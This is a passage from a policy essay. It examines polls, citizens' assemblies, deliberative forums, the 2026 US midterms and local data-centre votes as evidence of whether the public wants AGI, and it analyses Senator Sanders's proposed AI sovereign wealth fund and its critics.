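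On regulation, at least, pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI have found much the same as those who are. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and in Annenberg's survey 65% said it had done too little. These results are in line with the 73% FLI found in favour of heavy regulation. In September, Quinnipiac asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Mentioning China doesn't seem to make most people want to hurry, although the words "careful" and "risks" favoured the cautious answer.

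Slower development is an abstract drawback, however, and people respond more strongly to one they can picture. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Similarly, some of FLI's 64% would probably change their minds if a pollster told them that a ban might delay a treatment for their mother's dementia by ten years. The two sides dispute whether a ban would have that effect, so a fair question would have to give both sides' estimates.

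The Politico figures also conflict with Quinnipiac's March poll, in which respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Poll results therefore differ even on data centres, which are much easier to picture than superintelligence.

### Which uses people want first

The claim that AGI crowds out better uses of AI depends partly on what people prefer. If most people wanted AI for medicine and safer work and cared little about a general system, companies would be spending enormous sums on the wrong thing by the public's standards.

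FLI's survey comes closest to measuring this. It asked people to rate possible reasons for developing expert-level AI, and these are the shares who called each one a good reason:

| Reason to develop expert-level AI | Good reason |
|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% |
| Education and health care regardless of location or income | 75% |
| Speeding up economic growth | 70% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% |
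| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% |
| Creating new institutions for cooperation | 57% |

People clearly put health ahead of national rivalry. Health is also the argument that AI companies make least willingly to the government and most willingly to everyone else. But respondents rated the seven reasons rather than ranking them, so they could call all of them good without having to choose, and a majority did approve of every one. The question also assumes that expert-level AI is how to cure diseases, while critics argue that specialised tools might do it as well. The 83% would therefore include any respondents who wanted cures and didn't care what kind of software found them.

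Other polls compare uses of AI without ranking them. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in particular fields. People split almost evenly on health care, with 43% expecting more good and 45% more harm, but 64% expected more harm in education. They opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 51% to 36%, and split on its use for surveillance. The pollsters had seen a similar pattern the year before, when a computer scientist commenting on the results for Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) said that the mood "shifts when AI enters the hospital or the crime lab". These answers suggest that people judge AI use by use, which supports the researchers who want the field to set specific goals. They don't show that people would give up a general system to get the uses they like.

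In its most revealing question on whether AI should help or replace workers, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both together, 14% on a human alone and only 3% on the AI alone. In the same survey, 80% were unwilling to take a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor. Most people seem to want AI to assist hospital staff rather than replace them, even when it is more accurate, though patients who like having a doctor present may not want to pay for one.

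*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll on how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten respondents gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many to protecting workers. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Fox News also found that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. This ranking is close to the critics' own, but it concerns what government should protect, and a government could protect workers with taxes and unemployment insurance while companies kept building AGI.

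Politico made its respondents choose between worries. Higher electricity costs came first, with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job losses with 21%. This contradicts the assumption that the public's main fear is unemployment. The forced choice was useful because electricity bills rarely rank first when people can call everything important.

None of these polls made people choose between uses of AI, or between AI and other things that public money could buy. Wisconsin's researchers asked whether people supported federal funding for research that involves AI, and 46.5% did while 32.2% didn't, but the researchers didn't say what the money would otherwise pay for. Critics who say that the public would rather have better hospitals than AGI need a survey in which people divide a fixed sum between, say, a general AI system, cancer-screening software and more nurses. The polls on harm, speed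 and superintelligence are no substitute, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still give it half the money, while people with no objection to AGI might prefer to spend the whole sum on something else, such as school repairs.

### Whom people would trust to decide

The public-interest critique is also about who chooses the goal, and polls show widespread distrust of AI companies. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. About six in ten of Pew's respondents weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

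Public distrust extends to elected government as well as companies. Pew found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% said they trusted neither. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, voters largely agreed on caution but disagreed about who should regulate the technology.

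When FLI asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators a very close second, independent scientific organisations third and technology companies fourth. Wisconsin's researchers asked how future public debate on AI policy should be divided between science and the public's values, and respondents gave science 57% on average. Both results are uncomfortable for critics who want citizens themselves to decide. Many people appear to want somebody competent and independent to take charge, much as they do with medicines. That could still count as democratic authorisation if an elected legislature set up the body and could replace its members, but an international committee of scientists that answered to nobody would have the same fault that critics find in the companies.

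### Differences between countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of research on British and American opinion by the AI governance research group GovAI, found mixed feelings that may lean towards concern in both countries. It cautions against generalising to the rest of the world.

A 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Americans are among the most pessimistic. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of them think AI's effect on society today is negative, 10% think it is positive, and most think it is mixed. Gallup found a related pattern in an international study, which Gault (2026) describes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. People in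 wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

People in richer countries may have more to lose from AI. An accountant in Ohio with a mortgage has reason to fear a machine that does accounts, while a farmer in a district without a doctor may mostly see the benefits of a medical chatbot. People may also grow more suspicious of AI as they become familiar with it, or American news may carry more stories about AI disasters. Sampling may account for part of the difference. Ipsos usually conducts its international surveys online, so in countries where many people lack internet access, its respondents tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the population, and probably include few such farmers.

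These differences complicate the argument that everyone AGI affects should have a say in it. Critics usually assume that a wider vote would restrain American companies. If people in much of Asia and Latin America are as hopeful as Ipsos found, a worldwide vote might be more favourable to AI than an American one. However, excitement about AI is weak evidence of opinion on AGI in both Indonesia and the United States, because people may be thinking of the assistant on their phone.

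## What deliberation, use and elections add

Many people who answer survey questions about AI haven't made up their minds about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, in which 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest. That figure had barely changed since late 2024, but confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. AI improved a great deal in that time, but probably not in ways that would please one party and alarm the other. The presidency also passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and many respondents were probably judging AI by the politicians who promoted it.

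Respondents also knew less about AI than they thought. Some 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, about the same as guessing. Daily AI users got 49% right, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

Surveys have two further weaknesses as a guide to what the public wants. They rarely measure how much people care about the opinions they give, and people often use things they say they distrust. Other kinds of evidence can help. Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn and argue, adoption figures show what people use, and elections make voters weigh AI against their other concerns.

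### Answers in people's own words

Letting people talk is a simple improvement on multiple choice. In April 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 members of its American panel up to 12 questions each about what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Everyday use came up most, in 63% of the interviews. Long-term existential risk came up in 20%, and governance in 19%. YouGov wrote that the overall message "is not anti-AI".

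These people had volunteered to chat with an AI, so they were probably more comfortable with it than most. The opening prompt also suggested thinking about their experiences with AI and what they would like it to do for them, which helps explain why everyday use came first. The figure for existential risk is more informative. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only a fifth of YouGov's interviewees raised anything similar. People will agree that a danger is worrying when a pollster names it, even if they would not have mentioned it themselves.

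For Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to open-ended questions from late March to early April 2026. The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed", and most had little to say about particular AI companies. Their answers on war depended on the question. People leaned against using AI in warfare generally, but more supported than opposed a specific case in which AI processed targeting data in Iran. Asking only one of these questions would have missed this difference. Some respondents distinguished between a machine that analyses and a machine that decides, so the two answers may be consistent.

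Interviews like these can show what people mean, but they are a poor way to measure how many people share a view. One woman told YouGov's interviewer that she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, but didn't want people like Elon Musk and Sam Altman determining how her life should be, saying "That's for me to decide". Her view is close to the critics' objection about procedure, though a poll would probably have counted her as positive about AI.

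### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

Considered opinion is what people conclude after receiving information and discussing it. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, says more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have been held worldwide. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one on AI that a Swiss technical university organised with the University of Geneva in November 2025.

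The organisers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177, about 2.5% of those contacted, offered to give up four days. The volunteers included more graduates and fewer people on the political right. The organisers drew 40 people from the volunteers, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. The weighting corrected some of the imbalance, but it couldn't correct for unmeasured traits, such as how much people enjoy meetings, that might distinguish the volunteers from the others who were contacted.

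The participants set their own agenda. After hearing from experts and two members of parliament, they identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted secure funding for research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. An EPFL professor had given the introductory talk and spoken again the next day. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel steered, but they might not have noticed if the choice of speakers had influenced them.

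By the end, participants viewed AI more favourably on average than at the start. They summed up their attitude as "good servant, bad master", but they asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself and for everyone to remain free not to use it.

None of the 20 proposals concerned whether anyone should build AGI. In the questionnaire before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the participants didn't make that concern one of their five issues. They may have found it less pressing after discussing it, or thought that Switzerland could do little about it. The organisers call the results "a working basis" for academic and political reflection, and no public body had promised to act on them. Assemblies can have more effect, as in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on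 abortion and the government put the change to a referendum in 2018, which passed.

### Deliberation on the companies' questions

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts, so that pollsters can compare informed opinions with uninformed ones. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefings for balance.

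Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere took part in the project, which gathered opinions on questions that "the AI industry is considering", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Someone who thought that nobody should build more capable agents could have said so, but the guiding questions didn't ask about that.

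Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In discussion, they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. That is useful to a company designing an agent, but a survey could also have described the safeguards, so it is hard to know how much of the openness came from deliberating rather than from hearing about a better product. The companies can use the results as they wish, so participants have democratic input rather than decision-making power, although the lab describes the process as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents".

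The lab had held another deliberative poll a month earlier with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares them with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups are a strength because they let researchers separate the effects of deliberation from those of anything else that happened that month. But the agenda came from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters like jobs, health care and housing. It did not cover generative AI, let alone AGI.

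The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, reaches far more people with less discussion. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes a programme that collects responses from thousands of people in more than 70 countries and publishes the data for anyone to use. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the organisation launched the programme with Remesh and Prolific, two companies that run and recruit for online research, so people without internet access are likely to be missing. On the project's website, the organisation asks "What do you want from the future of artificial intelligence?" and displays a reply from a young man in Morocco who wants companies to stop implanting beliefs that serve their own interests. The question is at least open enough for someone to answer that nobody should build AGI.

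A later round dealt with how much freedom agents should have. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project's organisers admit that deployment "is happening right now" while people debate its merits. They believe that the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes decisions that laboratories shouldn't make alone. But the project can only inform the laboratories, which are free to ignore it.

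The Swiss assembly and the two Stanford polls did not cover whether to build AGI. Neither critics nor companies can therefore cite the results, including the Swiss participants' warmer feelings, to show whether an informed public would approve or reject the goal.

### Whether using AI means wanting AGI

Generative AI reached 53% of the population faster than personal computers or the internet did, according to The Decoder's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. The survey sampled online respondents, who may use AI more than other people, but it did the same in 2024, so the rise is probably real.

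Economists often trust what people choose over what they say, because choosing means giving something up. On that view, the public's complaints about AI matter less than how much people use it. The argument works best when people choose freely between real alternatives and know what they are choosing, but AI use often doesn't fully meet either condition.

Among employed Americans, 44% use AI for work, and 31% say their job requires it. If nearly all of those whose jobs require AI do use it, about seven in ten people who use AI at work are required to. Students whose courses include chatbot exercises also have to use it. Others use AI only to keep up, for instance with rival job applicants who polish their letters with it.

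Some people use AI without knowing it. In *国际观察丨美国中期选举*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Huang (2026) cites a survey by American political consultants in which nearly 40% of voters had got election information from AI summaries in search results. Only about half of those voters knew that AI had written the summaries.

Compulsion doesn't explain most use, though. In the Rutgers survey, 68% of respondents used AI for personal purposes. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some Americans asked chatbots for that help before the midterms. It would be condescending to attribute all of this to pressure or habit, and these examples are strong evidence against any claim that the public has no use for AI.

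Use of AI products is much weaker evidence about AGI. Among daily users, 48% are worried about AI, so about 13% of American adults both use it every day and worry about it. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole or who gets a medical procedure first. In the Swiss figures, 62% were satisfied with the AI tools they had used and 5% were dissatisfied, but only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly.

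Users keep moving to more capable models when they come out, which suggests that they want capability and not just convenience. A defender of the companies could point to this, and it is a better argument than counting users. But a person can want each improvement without wanting AGI. Each user also chooses only whether to use a model that already exists. Refusing it would make almost no difference to whether a company builds the next one, so even someone who strongly opposes AGI has little reason to give up a useful tool.

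### What the 2026 midterms decided

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and very few of them seem to have voted on AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. Before the election, AI ranked 11th among 16 issues in a Pew survey, according to Huang. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that this was not "the AI election" and that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

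Other journalists thought AI had more influence on the results. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. But Democrats also won in Kansas and South Carolina that night, so Brown might have won anyway.

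The two accounts can both be true. A voter angry that data centres have raised their electricity bill may well tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. AI can also affect an election without deciding it, if both sides adopt the same position. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from data centres. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of them during the campaign, and one lost while the other won. Voters who disliked data centres had less reason to choose a candidate on that issue, but they had already changed what the candidates promised.

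Politicians have been quick to claim a mandate. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails for AI (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Buchanan's polling gives this some support, since respondents included AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug makers, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. But this is a mandate to regulate an industry, and nobody voted on whether to build AGI. Congress could pass strict safety tests without changing the goal of building it.

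### Forty-one votes on data centres

Some voters did decide directly on part of the AI industry's plans. On the same day, communities in ten states held 41 local contests about data centres, and the side that favoured limiting them won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other large projects.

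The places that held these votes weren't a random sample of the country. A data centre usually gets onto a local ballot because somebody has proposed or fears one and opponents have organised. Some of the results, including those in Illinois, were only advisory (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Even so, 40 out of 41 is remarkable, and Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

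In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought data centres cost more than they were worth rose from 55% in October 2025 to 76% in 2026, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. Only 10% put data centres among their top two issues.

People mostly give local reasons, such as water, noise, land and electricity bills. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the results to Black environmental organisers who have fought over pollution for years. Someone with these objections might vote the same way on a warehouse or a chemical plant.

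National polls support this reading. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. So at least a quarter of them want the companies to continue but wouldn't support a data centre that close. Huang cites polling in which just over 40% of voters opposed new data centres in the country and more than 70% opposed them in nearby communities.

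A few of the objections go further. In focus groups, Buchanan heard people call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he told some participants that data centres run services like GPS and Netflix, they answered that these already worked fine and asked why anyone should build more. They were objecting to expansion itself, and their objection applies well to companies that want vastly more computing power for systems nobody has yet used. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than anger about any one thing AI had done. He also warned against treating local votes as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

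Unlike the assemblies, local votes have legal force, except where they are advisory. It is less certain how much they restrain the industry. According to State of AI, an investor's site, Tucson's city council rejected an Amazon-linked data centre by 7 votes to 0 in August 2025, and the project went ahead through the county and a state utility approval. But Hashim quotes a post-election warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. If that happened, votes about noise and water could slow AGI more than any public decision about AGI has so far.

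### Agreement and conflict with the polls

The evidence is most consistent on control. The Swiss participants wanted to limit what AI decides on its own, the Americans and Indians in Stanford's forum wanted to approve an agent's riskier actions, and the American public, which includes people who use AI every day, mostly opposes letting it make final decisions about people. This fits polls in which large majorities wanted doctors to work alongside AI. Polls had differed on whether people would accept a data centre nearby, and the local votes were much closer to the strong opposition Quinnipiac found.

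The evidence conflicts on how people feel about AI and how much priority they give it. American opinion of AI is negative and in some polls getting worse, but use keeps rising. Members of a Swiss assembly grew more favourable as they learned more, though one assembly of 40 people is weak evidence that Americans would do the same. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, yet almost none say that it decided their vote. Both answers can be sincere, since a person may want slower AI but want cheaper groceries more.

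The question of whether anyone should build AGI has come up only in surveys, so there is nothing to compare with the polls. An assembly could consider it. DemocracyNext concedes that such forums are slow, expensive and hard to scale, but governments have paid for them on other subjects, and researchers at the University of Edinburgh have published a call for a permanent one on AI in Britain. The Swiss participants started with a blank agenda and produced 20 proposals in four days, so a similar group with a single question could probably hear both sides in the same time.

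## Public ownership and publicly built AI

A citizens' assembly can only advise AI companies unless it has power over them. Some reformers want the public to own a share of the companies, while others want public institutions to build AI themselves.

These proposals would affect the goal of AGI differently. If the government owned half of OpenAI, the company could pursue AGI as it does now, and half of any profits would go to the public, which Seger and colleagues would call democratising benefits. The government's stake would change the company's goal only if the shares carried votes and somebody used them to do so. A public laboratory has to decide from the start what its models are for, and it can choose weather forecasting or the Romansh language over AGI.

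### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to public spending or to citizens. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) sets out his reasons. He thinks everybody should share in the proceeds of AI because the models learned from what everybody has written, drawn and recorded. He also wants the government to steer AI companies through voting shares, and to pay out the fund's income as dividends or spend it on the welfare state.

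An earlier R Street article answers that a model learning from public web pages is much like a person reading in a library. The comparison is fair for the learning, but a person reading in a library can't then serve a billion customers. The argument from training data also supports sharing more widely than the bill does. The bill's findings attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence", but only people in the United States would receive the payments.

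Sanders describes the transfer as a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives an example. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and hand them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but an investor who used to own 10% of it would own 5%.

Calling the tax "one-time" is slightly misleading, because a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion after the tax, and the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The company is now worth $210 billion, of which the fund holds $105 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion. The earlier private shareholders are left with $95 billion, $5 billion less than they had before the sale.

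The bill would tax any business that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers developing, distributing or selling any model whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. When Sanders introduced the bill, OpenAI was worth about $852 billion and Anthropic $965 billion, so a half stake in each would have made up about an eighth of the $7 trillion he expects the fund to hold. Most of the fund would be stakes in chipmakers, cloud businesses and other suppliers.

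Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate those from their AI business. By comparison, AT&T had almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s, and a local telephone network is easier to identify than an AI business. Google, for example, would have to decide whether a search engine that writes AI summaries counts as an AI business.

### Who would vote the shares

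Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent labour and another public safety or national security, and others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. They couldn't own shares in AI companies, or work for one in the five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the bill doesn't stagger their five-year terms, so one president and one Congress could replace nearly the whole commission at once.

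The commission would have full voting rights on its shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. Exactly half the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority, but not to pass anything alone. Shareholders rarely vote on what a laboratory should research, so board seats would matter more. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

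The fund would also receive half of every class of share. Anthropic's co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, so the company would apparently have to create a matching share for the government. The bill would therefore affect a kind of founder control that ordinary shareholders can't change.

Sanders told Roll Call (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026) that he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". LPE Project defends the plan and values it for giving the public both revenue and a voice in large firms. These powers go well beyond democratic input. It is less clear whether they amount to democratic authorisation of AGI, since voters would choose the commissioners only indirectly, through the politicians they elect, and the bill does not require the commission to consider whether AGI should exist.

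### What the fund could pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, proposes an annual dividend of 5%, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The dividend would total $350 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion, leaving $10 billion for health care, education and housing, before subtracting the commission's costs. That is only about twice what the Texas Permanent Fund gave the state's schools for a single year.

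The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, after costs, on direct payments and on raising living standards. A later Congress could spend the full amount on schools, or spend nothing, so the bill doesn't promise anyone $1,000.

The harder problem is finding the cash. No payment may require the fund to sell its shares, and Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from shareholder dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. Private owners of the other half would get the same dividend on each share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than ten times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. American shares as a whole have recently paid yearly dividends of a little over 1% of their value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about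 $206 a person.

Even the full $350 billion would be small if AI replaced a large share of workers. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* puts American workers' earnings in 2024 at almost $12 trillion. The fund's payout would be about 3% of that, spread over everyone, not just the people who had lost their jobs. An extra $1,000 would help a poor family a lot but wouldn't replace a salary.

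The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan doubts that the United States needs a fund. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, he argues that a government that issues its own currency can simply vote to pay people, and that only inflation really limits its spending. But ownership still matters, because if AI sharply increased the profits of a few firms, the public would own half of that increase under the bill, whereas cheques alone would leave the firms' owners as rich as before.

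### Investment, valuation and politics

R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* says the tax would take money that unprofitable AI companies need to reinvest. It mistakenly treats the bill as a tax on gross receipts. The $200 million receipts threshold only determines which companies have to hand over shares.

The objection is stronger for new companies. An investor in a robotics start-up would know that success meant giving up half of it. Someone who would have paid $20 million for a tenth of the company might now pay $10 million, or not invest at all. Taxing existing wealth does little to discourage investment if people believe the tax won't be repeated, but this one would apply again whenever another company crossed the threshold.

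Critics also reject the comparison with Norway and Alaska. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* points out that those funds grew from natural resources the state already controlled. Neither place seized half of any company. Sanders's supporters could say that the training data was the public's resource, but then the public's fair share would depend on how much of a company's value comes from data and how much from its engineers and chips, and the bill gives no reason for setting that share at half.

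The $7 trillion depends on share prices, which may be far too high. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the progressive economist Dean Baker argues that they are, noting that Nvidia's value peaked at roughly 20% of American GDP, while Microsoft's peaked below 6% in the late-1990s technology bubble. Baker also fears that a fund would give more money to billionaires, but that objection doesn't fit this bill, which takes the shares without paying for them. Sanders told the Associated Press, "We’re not going to lose any money" if a bubble bursts. People wouldn't lose money they had invested, but those who had come to rely on the fund's payments would lose part of their income.

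Norway handles that risk by spreading its oil money over thousands of companies around the world, whereas the AI fund would keep its wealth in one industry. The fund would also lose value if Sanders's other proposals succeeded. R Street notes that he wants to pause data-centre construction, and he has since backed a ban on superintelligence. The $7 trillion estimate comes from investors who expect fast growth, though it isn't hypocritical to want both a share of the profits and a slower industry.

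R Street also expects taxpayers to end up rescuing the companies. The bill forbids the commission from using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could pay for one with other money. The government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, even though they had stated on their debt that the government didn't guarantee it. Lenders who expect the same for AI companies would have less reason to watch the risks those companies take. Avi-Yonah (2026), a tax scholar, replies that the government already shares corporate losses, because companies can deduct losses from their future taxable profits. This argument applies to ordinary losses but not to a rescue.

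Politicians would also be tempted to use the shares to influence the companies. Baker, who admires Sanders, asks why any progressive would want to give President Trump more power over private business. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* describes how politicians lobbied General Motors and Chrysler over which dealerships and plants to close when the Treasury owned shares in both companies. Politicians could want much more from an AI company, including influence over the answers it gives to billions of people.

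Commissioners whom the president couldn't easily dismiss would provide some protection. The Trump administration has bought shares in more than a dozen companies without any independent commission, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware. If the government is going to own shares in technology companies anyway, published votes and fixed terms are better than no safeguards.

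Another worry is that a common owner would stop the companies from competing. American law generally prohibits one person from being a director of two competing firms. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" rivals' competitive conduct, but the American Action Forum asks how anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same instructions.

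For people who want to slow the race to AGI, the ban on coordination may be the bigger problem. Anthropic says it won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. An owner with half the votes at every American laboratory could in principle slow them all at once, but a court might well rule that this was coordination. The commission could still hold back only one laboratory, but that would mostly help its rivals.

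### A public that profits from the race

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of respondents favoured making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Some of the plan's most thoughtful opponents are on the left, and they worry about this popularity. Nolan argues that Americans would start to think as investors instead of citizens. The companies' profits would rise as they automated more jobs and built more capable systems, so the public would have a reason to stop objecting. He points to the experience of union pension fund trustees as evidence.

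In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) make a similar case about government. (Sanders here is Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, not the senator.) They argue that if Nvidia's value doubled, the fund's stake in it would double too, and the fund's managers would be as eager as any private investor for Nvidia to sell more chips. Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate action. Prospect adds that Norway still issues licences to drill in the Arctic.

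Both articles recommend taxes and regulation instead. Sanders and Schneier mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use. But a government that taxes AI also earns more when AI grows, so if receiving money from an industry corrupts a government's judgement, a large enough tax would do so too. Norway's wealth fund, for example, invests only abroad, so the state's financial interest in Norwegian oil comes from taxes, oilfields it owns directly and a separate stake of about two-thirds in the oil company Equinor.

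Revenue doesn't always have that effect. Cigarette taxes bring in billions, yet many governments have kept extending smoking bans. The visibility of the payment probably matters, because voters rarely defend a line in the budget the way they defend a cheque sent to them. Alaska's fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982, set at $1,200 for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). When Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016 to save money, he became deeply unpopular, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it in full.

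Still, $1,000 a year is unlikely to persuade an accountant to welcome a machine that takes a $70,000 job. The money would have more influence on people who don't expect to lose their jobs, and the most on a Congress that had come to rely on hundreds of billions of dollars. Baker's alternative would reduce the temptation to meddle by having all companies pay their corporate tax in non-voting shares, so that a 25% tax meant 25% of the shares. This would spread the public's stake across the whole economy, but AI companies would still choose their own goals.

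### What the companies have offered

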